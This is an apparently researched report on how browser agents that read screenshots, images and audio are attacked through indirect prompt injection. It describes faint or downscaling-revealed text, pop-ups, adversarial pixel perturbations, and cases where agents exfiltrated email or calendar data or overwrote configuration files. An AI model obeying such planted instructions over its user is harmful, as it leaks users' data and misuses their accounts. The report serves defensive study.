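# Browser agents that process images and audio: security exposure and containment

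## How a browser agent takes in pages, pictures and sound

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types, uploads files and moves between sites until it has finished a task. Some agents are built into a browser, as in Perplexity's Comet. Others control an ordinary browser from outside through automation software; *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) gives Browser Use as an example. Google has built an agent into Chrome, while Anthropic and OpenAI offer Chrome extensions. OpenAI also had its own browser, Atlas, which security researchers tested. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, from OpenAI, gives August 9, 2026 as Atlas's last day and says its browsing functions moved into ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

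A browser agent has to process text, pictures and recordings that strangers have put on web pages. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in this material and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this attacker, who controls only the data, with the attacker in a direct prompt injection, who is typically the user and controls all of the model's input. An injection is visual if it arrives through an image or the rendered look of a page, and auditory if it arrives through sound.

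The owner of a small online shop might tell a browser agent to log in to the store's admin site, write captions for 200 photographs from suppliers and transcribe 20 voice messages from customers. The agent then publishes the captions on the public product pages and drafts replies to the customers. It has the owner's login the whole time.

### One step of the loop

An agent works in short cycles. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each cycle into four stages. First, the software around the model, often called the harness, builds an observation of the current page, usually a screenshot plus a list of elements the agent could act on, each with an identifier such as a number. The model receives this observation and the task, and replies in ordinary language. On a shopping site, for example, the reply might recommend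 clicking element 21 because that button opens the next photograph. The harness then searches the reply for a command in the expected format and discards the explanation. Finally, it looks up which element has the number 21 and has the browser click it. The page changes and the cycle begins again.

Only the command reaches the browser, so the model may give a sensible explanation in its reply and still click the wrong thing. The numbers that identify page elements can also change. The web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) refreshes its element references whenever the state of the page changes, so number 21 may refer to a different button a moment later.

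Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write the model's part of the cycle as a function, here for an agent that works from screenshots alone:

*a*ₜ = π(*p*, *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

The action *a*ₜ at step *t* depends on the prompt *p* (the developer's standing instructions plus the user's task), the history *h*ₜ of earlier screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot *x*ₜ. Anyone who controls part of *x*ₜ therefore has some influence over the action. That influence can continue after the agent leaves the page, because each screenshot becomes part of the history for later steps. Some harnesses drop old images to save space but keep text. In the design presented in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026), the model describes what is new on the screen at each step, and those descriptions stay in its input after the images are removed, so a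 sentence copied from a photograph at step 3 could still be there at step 30.

### Screenshot-only and element-list agents

The two main types of browser agent differ in what the harness gives them. A screenshot-only agent, which papers often call a computer-use agent, receives only the rendered picture of the page and clicks by naming a position on the screen. An element-list agent, often called a browser-use agent, receives a screenshot and an indexed list of the page's interactive elements, each with a role (button, link, text field) and a label, and clicks by naming an index. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both types.

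The element list comes from the page's code. Browsers hold each page as a tree of elements, the document object model (DOM), and derive from it a simpler accessibility tree for screen readers. A harness can turn either tree into text. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a vision-based agent may have to scroll before it can select a button below the visible area, while an agent working from the tree may already have that button in its input. Gemini in Chrome appears to work partly this way. According to DEJAN AI's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, a third-party analysis, Chrome builds a map of the page in which every element has an identifier and a screen position.

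Neither type necessarily receives everything that determines what a click will do. A link's destination is in the page's HTML, and the screenshot shows only the button. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack pages to exploit this, using an ordinary-looking notice with a button whose destination was not visible in the screenshot. The element list they describe held an index, a role and a label for each item, so it would not show the destination either.

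### From image file to model input

A supplier's photograph goes through several conversions before a model processes it. The browser requests the file and decodes the compressed data, typically JPEG or PNG, into a grid of coloured pixels. It scales the grid to fit the space the page allots and draws it among the other elements. The harness then takes a screenshot of the rendered page, which either the harness or the model's preprocessing may shrink to a size the model accepts.

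The model then cuts the picture into small square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels yields 80 × 50 = 4,000 patches. A neural network called an image encoder converts the patches into lists of numbers called vectors. Many models merge neighbouring patches to save computation. The language model processes the resulting vectors together with those that represent the words of the prompt. It can read lettering in a picture without a separate text-recognition program, so words printed on a packet in a product photograph can affect its output much as typed words can.

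Scaling an image down discards much of its detail. If a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph appears on the admin page as a 200 by 150 thumbnail, each thumbnail pixel stands for 400 in the original. An agent that writes captions may instead pass the original file to the model, but the file is usually still scaled down to fit the model's size limit. The owner who opens the photograph at full size then sees different pixels from those the model received, and an attacker can prepare an image whose instructions become visible only after downscaling.

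Resizing also complicates clicking. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* measures click positions from the top-left corner of the visible page and notes that these differ from positions in a resized image, so the harness has to convert between them. The screenshot-only agent that Zhang and colleagues tested gives positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000, so on a page area 1,280 pixels wide, a horizontal value of 500 corresponds to pixel 640.

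### Two routes for sound

A recording can reach the model as a transcript or as sound. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) supports both routes in one set of test websites. For a transcript, the agent gives the recording's address with a start and an end time, and Whisper, a speech-recognition model, returns the words. The harness inserts the transcript into the accessibility tree as extra nodes, so the speaker's words appear in the same block of text as the page's buttons and headings. For sound, a model that accepts audio receives the chosen segment directly.

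Audio-language models take in sound without a transcript, and Chen and colleagues describe three ways of building them. One design converts the sound into a sequence of codes from a fixed list and adds those codes to the model's vocabulary, so that speech becomes a string of tokens, as text does. Another keeps continuous measurements of the sound and uses a small adapter network to map them into the numerical space the model uses for words. A hybrid design gives the model both the codes and the continuous measurements.

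Transcribing audio loses information. A transcript keeps the words of a complaint but not the tone, and Li and Shi note that chimes and error beeps yield no useful transcript. However, a person or a program can check a transcript before the agent acts on it, while direct audio input leaves no such record unless someone makes one separately.

How much an agent gains from hearing the original audio is less clear. Kerboua and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 tasks from their music and video sites. It completed 16.5% with no access to the media, 38.0% with transcripts and still frames, and 41.8% with direct audio and video. The last two figures differ by only three tasks, too few to establish that direct input is better. Some access clearly helped. On the 43 tasks that titles and thumbnails were not enough to solve, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14.0% without transcripts and frames and 48.8% with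 them.

### Which agents take in sound

*Building Browser Agents* (2025), an account of running a browser agent in production for a year, reported that such agents typically lacked integrated audio perception. Li and Shi wrote in 2026 that the standard agent takes one screenshot every three to five seconds and has no audio channel.

The documentation for current extensions centres on text and pictures. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* describes one browser permission that lets the extension read page text and another that lets it click, type and take screenshots, but presents neither as a way to receive sound. OpenAI lists page text, screenshots and tool calls as examples of browser content that enters Codex's context. Neither description rules out audio input by other means. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* advertises spoken conversation through Gemini Live, which takes the user's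 voice from the microphone. Google's *Help right where you need it* adds that Gemini in Chrome can summarise YouTube videos, but the summaries could be based on either captions or the soundtrack.

Developers can add audio transcription to an agent that lacks it. Kerboua and colleagues gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a browser-control tool and a separate tool that transcribes recordings embedded in pages. Li and Shi instead captured the computer's sound output and transcribed it with Whisper whenever the volume rose above a threshold. The methods differ in whose audio can reach the agent. The transcription tool processes a recording the agent has selected, while capturing the sound output picks up anything that plays, so an advertisement that starts by itself would enter the transcript along with the customer's message. Some agents fetch media without anyone asking for a particular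 file. Chen and colleagues name OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent that can automatically retrieve media from web pages, messages and third-party applications.

The shop would realistically process its customers' audio files with either a transcription tool or an audio-language model.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Conventional software can be built to keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program, for example, sends the query and the customer's name separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command. A language model lacks this separation because it converts the owner's task, the admin page, the photograph and the voice message into vectors in one sequence, then computes its next word from the whole sequence.

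Developers use special markers to show where the user's message and a tool's output begin, and they train the model to give the user's message more weight. But the markers are themselves part of the input, and the preference is a learned tendency that unusual input can overcome. Du and colleagues start from this weakness, and their attacker succeeds because the agent cannot distinguish benign from malicious page content.

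A rule to ignore every instruction on a page would not help much, because browsing consists largely of following such instructions, such as choosing a size on a form or signing in again when a session expires. Zhang and colleagues used a fake version of that sign-in notice. They also tested three written warnings in the agent's prompt, but none lowered the success of their standard attacks on either type of agent. They ran these tests on one fairly small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and larger models may resist better.

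Sound makes it even harder to distinguish material for analysis from the user's commands. Chen and colleagues observe that speech can be either, or both in one recording. A customer who says "cancel my order and refund the card" is making a request for the owner to consider, but an agent that treats it as a command may try to issue the refund.

### What the same-origin policy protects

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website's code from reading another website's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. If the owner has the admin site open in one tab and a supplier's site in another, code on the supplier's page can send a request to the admin site. The browser may attach the owner's login cookie, the data that proves the owner has signed in, but it will not let that code read the response unless the admin site permits it.

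This rule does not stop an agent from reading the supplier's page, switching tabs, reading the order list and typing what it found into a form somewhere else. No website's code crosses a boundary in the process. Each site receives only clicks and keystrokes from a signed-in user's session, which the policy is meant to allow. The supplier's code still cannot read the order list, but a supplier who can steer the agent can use it to get the list. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports a demonstration by the security firm Zenity in which hidden text on a newsletter page led Atlas to open the user's WhatsApp session and message every contact. A University of Washington study found serious risks of this kind in four of seven AI browsers, according to Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026).

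An agent's reach depends on which logins it has. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the built-in browser keeps its state separate from the user's Chrome profile, while the Chrome extension uses the profile's existing cookies and signed-in sessions. Google's agent can go further and sign in to sites by itself because it has access to Google's password manager, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. A separate browser would keep the shop's agent away from the owner's bank and private email, but not from the admin site, because the task requires that login.

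### Who controls each input in the shop

Suppliers and customers never touch the agent's settings, yet they determine much of what the model processes.

| Input | Who can shape it | Form in which it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent's developer | Text |
| The task | The shop's owner | Text |
| Layout and buttons of the admin site | The company that runs the shop software | Screenshot, with or without an element list |
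| Order notes, product titles and file names on the admin site | Customers and suppliers | The same screenshot or list |
| 200 photographs | Suppliers, and anyone who can alter their files | Image patches |
| 20 voice messages | Customers, or anyone posing as one | Transcript or direct audio |
| Captions, transcripts and notes from earlier steps | The model, working from suppliers' and customers' material | Text in the history |

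The admin site is easy to misjudge because all its pages come from one trusted address, even though a customer may have typed the order note on one of them. A filter that trusts pages by their address would let that note through. The model's captions and transcripts are also easy to misjudge. They look like internal working notes, but their content comes from a stranger's photograph or voice message, and the agent reuses them when it publishes and drafts replies.

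## Instructions written into images and screenshots

A supplier who wants to steer the shop's agent can write an instruction into one of the 200 photographs. The letters may be too faint for the owner to notice, or they may appear only after software shrinks the picture. An instruction can also sit in plain view, in a pop-up, an advert or a message, if the owner has left the agent to work alone. (Attackers can alter pixels without writing any words too, but that exploits a different weakness.)

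### Faint text

In October 2025 Brave, whose browser competes with Comet, published an attack its security staff had carried out on Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes hiding instructions in an image on the page, in faint light-blue letters on yellow. Comet passed the words from the screenshot to its model without separating them from the user's question, and the model followed them. According to Simon Willison's commentary of the same title, the user had asked only who the author was. The hidden text sent the assistant to the user's Perplexity account page to find an email address, and then to an outside web address that included that email address.

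Web accessibility guidelines measure how well text stands out with a contrast ratio:

contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

*L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Luminance is a weighted sum of red, green and blue light, with weights of about 0.21, 0.72 and 0.07. Black on white has a contrast ratio of 21, and the guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text. Brave published no colour codes, so this example uses a standard light blue (red 173, green 216, blue 230) on pure yellow (255, 255, 0). Their luminances are 0.637 and 0.928, so the ratio is 0.978 / 0.687, or about 1.4.

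The two colours are much further apart in the image data than this ratio suggests. Their blue values are 230 and 0, almost the full range, but blue light contributes only 7% of luminance. People make out thin strokes mainly by brightness, so they may see at most a slight tint where the letters are. The model receives all three colour values for each pixel and can use the difference in blue.

Nearly transparent text can also escape people's notice. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, used a transparent overlay with text at 3% opacity, below the roughly 5% at which people typically start to notice it. Black text at 3% opacity on a white screen changes the pixel value from 255 to 247, a contrast ratio of about 1.07. This attack requires a way to draw over the phone's screen, which a supplier who sends a picture doesn't need.

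Making the text harder for people to see can also make the attack less reliable. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) added one line of text to the top of document images and counted a success only when the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right arguments. With a solid black strip behind the line, the attack succeeded in 47% of cases on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the strip nearly matched the page, the rate dropped to 0% on Claude and GPT-5.5 but only to 77% on Gemini. Letters 8 pixels high gave similar rates of 7% on Claude, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), blending the lettering into the picture pixel by pixel hid it from people, but the attack then succeeded at most 10% of the time. An attacker who hides the text therefore has to know or guess that the product's model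 can still read it.

Injections of this kind are already on the web, mostly as page text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted 2,397 cases that used colour or contrast to hide text, 1,358 that used tiny lettering and 20 that used transparency. Some of the 2,397 were probably visible, because the paper classed any contrast ratio below 4.5 as poor, and most people can read mid-grey text on white, which has a ratio of about 3.9. Low-contrast page text also appears in screenshots, so it can reach an agent that sees only screenshots.

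In the Comet attack, a user watching the screen would have seen an ordinary picture, although the assistant's visit to the account page might have revealed the attack. The attacker needed only an image on a page that the user would screenshot, not access to Comet's model. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025 and published it on October 21. Its post mentions no fix, and Willison said it was unclear whether Perplexity had made one.

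### Text that appears after resizing

Software shrinks a picture by computing each new pixel from a group of old ones. Suppose it reduces a 4 by 4 block to one pixel, and the block has fifteen white pixels (255) and one black pixel (0). Nearest-neighbour resampling copies a single pixel from the block, so if it copies the black one, the result is black. Averaging all sixteen gives 15 × 255 / 16, or about 239, which is close to white. An attacker can make black letters appear in the small picture by placing black pixels in the copied positions wherever a letter should appear. The large picture then has only scattered black dots, which a busy photograph can conceal.

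Bicubic resampling, another common method, uses the whole block but weights the pixels unequally. In OpenCV, a widely used image library, each of the four central pixels contributes about 35% of the result at this scale, compared with 6.25% in a plain average. The outer pixels have small weights, some negative. Four black pixels in the centre are enough to turn the result black, while averaging would give about 191.

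The security firm Trail of Bits exploited these unequal weights in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published in August 2025. The firm adjusted selected pixels in the large dark areas of a picture. Downscaling turned the dark background red, and the lettering, which the firm had left largely unchanged, stood out in black.

Its main target was the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture and saw no preview of the smaller version. The hidden text then led the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The Zapier connection's default configuration approved every tool call automatically, so the data was sent without asking the user to confirm.

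Trail of Bits also demonstrated the scaling attack on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. Most of these products are chat or developer tools, but browser agents depend on the same kind of resizing.

The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but has to work out how the product shrinks images. Trail of Bits did this by submitting test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the distortions. *Chameleon* (2025) automated the search by adjusting each image according to the target model's responses. It reported a success rate of 84.5%, compared with an average of 32.1% for images that were not adjusted this way.

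Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used a different method, which does not depend on individual pixels. They had an image generator work letter shapes into the texture of fabric, leaves or reptile scales. Fine detail disguises the letters at full size, and shrinking the image removes that detail. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after shrinking. The average success rate across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Many models receive images larger than 336 pixels, so this attack matters mainly when an image has been shrunk a great deal. However, all the tests began with 512-pixel images, so they do not show what happens when a browser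 turns a 4,000-pixel photograph into a thumbnail.

Agents that read the hidden text usually did not obey it. Zhao and colleagues placed their images on web pages and gave them to two agents. The Gemini 3 Flash agent reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs but took a relevant malicious action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% for the baseline. For the GPT-4o agent, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%, with a baseline of 1.67%. The increase in malicious actions over the baseline was five runs out of 300 for Gemini 3 Flash and six out of 300 for GPT-4o.

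Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid downscaling and limit the dimensions of uploads instead. This advice suits a chat window better than a browser agent, whose screenshots contain photographs that the browser has already scaled. Switching to a safer resizing method would not be enough either. Averaging dilutes the isolated black pixels in the example above, but when Zhao and colleagues used a form of averaging to defend a smaller open model, their own attack still succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 68% without the defence.

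A user looking at the original picture would not see the instruction. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that the victim may never see the rescaled version either, particularly in a command-line tool. But if the lettering appears in a thumbnail on the admin page, an attentive owner could see it there. Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek mentions a fix by Google or Genspark.

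### Instructions in plain view

An attacker doesn't need to hide the text if nobody is watching the agent. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) drew clickable boxes on the screens of agents doing easy tasks from two benchmarks, one for desktop computers and one for websites. Each box contained a summary of the user's task, an instruction to click on the box and a fake OK button. The agents used versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they clicked the box in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The experiment did not carry out these clicks, so it does not show what would have happened next.

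The wording of the pop-ups accounted for nearly all of the clicks, since blank boxes drew clicks in less than 4% of steps. The summary of the user's task mattered a great deal, but a real attacker would often not know the task. When a model had to guess it from the screen, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for a screenshot-only agent and from 62.1% to 8.0% for an agent that also received a list of the website's elements. Screenshot-only agents had trouble finding the box without its exact coordinates. Replacing the OK button with an advertisement label reduced clicks somewhat, but the click rate stayed above 55% in every setting. A general warning in the prompt to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

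*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks by someone who knows neither the user's task nor the agent's design. The benchmark first appeared in June 2025 and has 306 cases on imitations of five platforms: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In one group of cases, the user asks for the cheapest pair of glasses, and a pop-up on the shopping page contains an instruction to upload a private file. On Messenger and email, the instruction arrives as a message. The attacker can place all of these instructions without breaking into a platform.

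The benchmark counts an attempt when the agent acts on the attacker's task and a success when it completes the whole task. Three language models judged each log by majority vote. On 100 logs that the researchers also labelled by hand, the vote was right about completion in 95. Of the 306 cases, 219 were for computer-use agents, which had access to local files and commands and worked from screenshots on Anthropic's framework. The other 87 were for browser-use agents running on the open-source Browser Use framework. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

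| Agent type and model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Computer-use: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Browser-use: GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Browser-use: GPT-4o | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Browser-use: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
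| Browser-use: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Browser-use: Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| Browser-use: DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the highest rates, 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents. Browser-use agents could also read the malicious text in the pages' HTML without looking at the picture, so the 100% rate is not a purely visual result. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, still completed 79% of the attacks on the Amazon page.

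Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' lower rates partly to Anthropic's training and an extra layer of defence in its framework. Claude Sonnet 3.7's results on Amazon fit this explanation, with a rate of 31.7% in Anthropic's framework and 100% in Browser Use. On Messenger, however, its rate was higher in Anthropic's framework (46.2%) than in Browser Use (16.7%). The two types of agent also faced different malicious tasks, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the defences.

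In the email cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.67% of the time when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.67% of the time when the user had asked for a summary. Sending data to a stranger looks more like a normal step when the task already involves writing messages. An agent that drafts replies to the shop's customers therefore faces the higher risk. Having it summarise their messages first, without the ability to send anything, might help.

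Every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, and plain instructions of this kind work less well on newer ones. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested instructions in the style of VPI-Bench in a setting where the user asks a question about a document image. The attacks produced the intended tool call in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the three models revealed private information from its standing instructions in response.

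Attackers who could query the model and revise the text did much better. In their images, they asked the model to begin its answer with particular words, which it could do while still answering the user's question. Another language model repeatedly rewrote this instruction, using up to 1,600 queries per case. Chen, Tsai and colleagues used this method to obtain the 47%, 47% and 85% tool-call rates mentioned above, and the models revealed private information in at least 90% of cases. Instructions developed against Claude Opus 4.7 also worked on models the attacker had not queried, in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

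In these tests the image was part of the user's message, while a browser agent's screenshots often reach the model as tool output. The researchers expect their attack to be weaker in tool output, because developers train models to give it less authority, but they did not test this.

In a test on a simulated version of the agent OpenClaw in a Discord chat, text alone got GPT-5.5 to overwrite one of the agent's configuration files in 0% of cases, while text with an image succeeded in 90%. OpenClaw loads these files at every launch, so the change could affect later sessions until someone noticed it. One of the images also worked on a real OpenClaw agent and caused a malicious script to run.

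A person watching the screen could see all these pop-ups, messages and added lines. Zhang, Yu and Yang deliberately made their boxes look suspicious to people, and Cao and colleagues assume that the user has left the agent unsupervised. Better imitations would be harder to catch, and many people would accept the false sign-in notice that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used in their benchmark. In the pop-up study, the attacker knew the user's task and the position of the box. In VPI-Bench, the attacker needed only a place to put the text. The strongest attacks on newer models depended on repeated queries.

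Brave found a flaw in Fellou, another AI browser, that the vendor could patch, whereas neither the pop-up study nor VPI-Bench describes a single flaw of that kind. Asking Fellou to go to a website was enough to send the page's visible text to its model, and instructions in that text could override the user's request. In the demonstration, text on a page told the agent to open Gmail and pass on the title of the latest email. Chaikin and Sahib reported this to Fellou on August 20, 2025, and their post does not mention a fix there either.

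### Showing users what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends that developers always show users a preview of the image the model receives. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the abstract of a talk on the same research, lists this among its mitigations. The preview should reveal text that appears only after resizing, if the user looks at it, because the letters are legible in the smaller version.

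A preview does not help with faint text, because the owner and the model already have the same picture and the patch of yellow would still look blank. Software would have to strengthen the contrast first. Du and colleagues' detector does something similar. It reverses light and dark before extracting text and uses a brightness threshold of 240 out of 255 to pick out near-white regions. The yellow in the earlier example has a brightness of about 226 by the usual greyscale formula, which is below that threshold, so a setting that reveals pale grey text on white can miss pale blue text on this yellow.

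Developers could instead display the words that a text-recognition program finds in each picture. This would expose many faint instructions, but the program might miss text that the agent's model can read. Models also differ widely in their ability to read such text. In the web-agent test by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction more than twice as often as GPT-4o did from the same images.

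Users can already see the text in pop-ups and messages, but they have to judge whether it is genuine and have very little time to do so. An agent that takes a screenshot every three to five seconds produces 720 to 1,200 images an hour, on top of the 200 photographs. A user who examined them all would save little by using an agent.

A program can do some of this checking. ScaleGuard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built, compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions and rejects the picture if text consistently appears only in the smaller ones. It reduced the success rate of their attack from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 images, and from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 images after the attacker had one round to adapt. It rejected none of the 110 clean pictures in these tests, but that is a small sample. A model must view all ten versions of every picture. ScaleGuard would also miss an instruction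 that it can read equally well at every size, because it looks only for text that changes with size.

Trail of Bits considers limiting what an injection can do a stronger defence than a preview, and it recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. In the calendar attack, the user would have been asked to approve an email to a stranger. That request can raise suspicion even if the user never finds the hidden text, provided it shows the real recipient and the data to be sent.

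## Altered images that change what the agent clicks

An image can steer an agent without containing any words. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker makes small changes to many pixels, calculated to make a model produce the output the attacker wants. People see the same picture, perhaps with slight grain. A text-recognition program doesn't detect the attack because the image contains no text.

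### How an attacker calculates the changes

The attacker limits how far any pixel's red, green or blue value may move on a scale from 0 to 255. A limit of 16/255, common in studies of web agents, allows 16 steps up or down. A brown pixel with values of 120, 90 and 60 could become anything from (104, 74, 44) to (136, 106, 76). A thumbnail of 200 by 150 pixels has 90,000 of these values. Changing one of them has almost no effect on a model, but the attacker can choose all 90,000 changes so that their effects add up.

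Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, write the attacker's aim in a simple form:

maximise log π(*z* | *x* + *δ*) over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

- *x* is the original image and *δ* is the set of changes, so *x* + *δ* is the altered image.
- *z* is the text the attacker wants from the model, such as a command to click a particular product.
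- π(*z* | *x* + *δ*) is the probability that the model π produces *z* when it receives the altered image. The logarithm makes the calculation easier and does not affect which *δ* is best.
- ‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and *ε* is the budget.

An attacker with the model's weights can work out, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it makes *z* more likely. The standard method, projected gradient descent, moves each value a little in the direction that makes *z* more likely, pulls back any that exceed the budget, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Without the weights, the attacker can do the calculation on a different model and hope that the finished image also works on the target, which researchers call transfer.

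### One product photo or a whole page

Wu and colleagues built VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 tasks on test versions of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker could alter one image of their own, such as a product photo, that took up less than 5% of the page's pixels. In some tasks the attacker tried to make the agent add their product to the cart, and in others to make it misreport a price or colour.

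The highest success rate, 67%, came from attacking a small open model that captioned the page's images for an agent running on GPT-4V. The attacker had the captioning model's weights, and 92% of that model's captions contained the attacker's text. Replacing GPT-4V with GPT-4o lowered the success rate to 31%. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, the attacker had to rely on transfer from CLIP, a family of open models that match pictures with text. The success rate was then 19%, and it fell to 10% when the agent used no captions.

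The shop's owner might well use a cheap open model to caption 200 photographs. A supplier who guessed which model could alter a photo so that its caption includes words the supplier chose.

In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) altered the whole page instead. Their attack, now known as WebInject, made agents running on five open models produce the exact target action 96% to 98% of the time. However, the attacker has to edit the page's source code, which a supplier or advertiser normally cannot do.

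Even an attacker with that access has to account for the user's monitor, because computers adjust colours to suit the display, so the pixels in a screenshot differ slightly from those on the page. When the researchers calculated noise on a screenshot and then added it to the page, the attack failed in every test. WebInject succeeded because they trained a neural network to imitate the colour adjustment and included that network in the calculation.

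### Why attacks fail when the page changes

Marketplaces constantly reorder their listings and change the adverts around them, so an attacker who uploads a product photo can't predict where it will appear or what will be next to it. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier attack methods on simulated pages that varied in this way. Averaged over six websites, they succeeded 3.9% to 11.1% of the time, depending on the model.

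The same paper introduced Chameleon, an attack unrelated to the image-scaling attack of that name. It calculates the perturbation over many simulated pages, each with different products and a different position for the attacker's image. It also rewards changes that draw the model's attention to that image. Chameleon's average success rate ranged from 16.6% to 50.1% across four open models, though with a perturbation budget of 32/255. An attempt counted as successful only if the model produced the exact command to visit a particular web address, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. In a demonstration on a copy of a music site, one altered image led an agent to open a promotional site instead of the playlist the user had requested.

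Attacks on element-list agents can also fail because an element's number may differ between the page used to prepare the image and the page the customer's agent loads. Suppose the attacker's product is number 21 on the first page, and the attacker trains the image to produce "click 21". On the customer's page, that product may be number 17 and a competitor's may be number 21, so the image could make the agent click 21 as intended and still send the sale to the competitor.

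The attacker also has to influence the right part of the model's reply. In the four agent configurations that Han and colleagues studied, the full replies an attacker might aim for averaged 59 to 125 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which only 6 to 16 determined the command. An attacker who targets the full reply is therefore working mostly on text that the harness discards.

Han and colleagues repeated three earlier attacks and counted only the actions the browser carried out. Chameleon had the highest average success rate, at 17.4%. They had to adapt it to their tasks by replacing the web address with a fixed element number, which works poorly on pages that change.

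### How WebMirage follows the attacker's item

WebMirage, the attack that Han and colleagues published in October 2026, accounts for all these changes. It first identifies the slots where the attacker's image could appear, such as the equally sized positions in a product grid. It then builds many versions of the page, varying the image's slot and the other sellers' images around it. For each version, it rebuilds the element list and finds the number now assigned to the attacker's item. A separate analysis of the agent's source code traces which parts of a reply become the browser command, and the calculation targets only those parts.

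In slightly simplified notation, the objective is:

minimise 𝔼ₖ,꜀ [ *L*( *I*(*v* + *δ*, *b*ₖ, *c*), *q*ₖ, *y*ₖ ) ] over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

- *v* is the attacker's image, *k* is the slot it occupies, and *b*ₖ is the position and size of that slot.
- *c* is the set of other images in the remaining slots.
- *I* is the screenshot of the resulting page.
- *q*ₖ contains the user's task, the agent's history and the element list for that version of the page.
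- *y*ₖ is the command that clicks the attacker's item in that version.
- *L* is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that determine the command, so it is low when the command is likely.
- 𝔼 is the average over slots and sets of other images.

The same *δ* has to work across all these versions because the attacker cannot revise the image once it is on the site.

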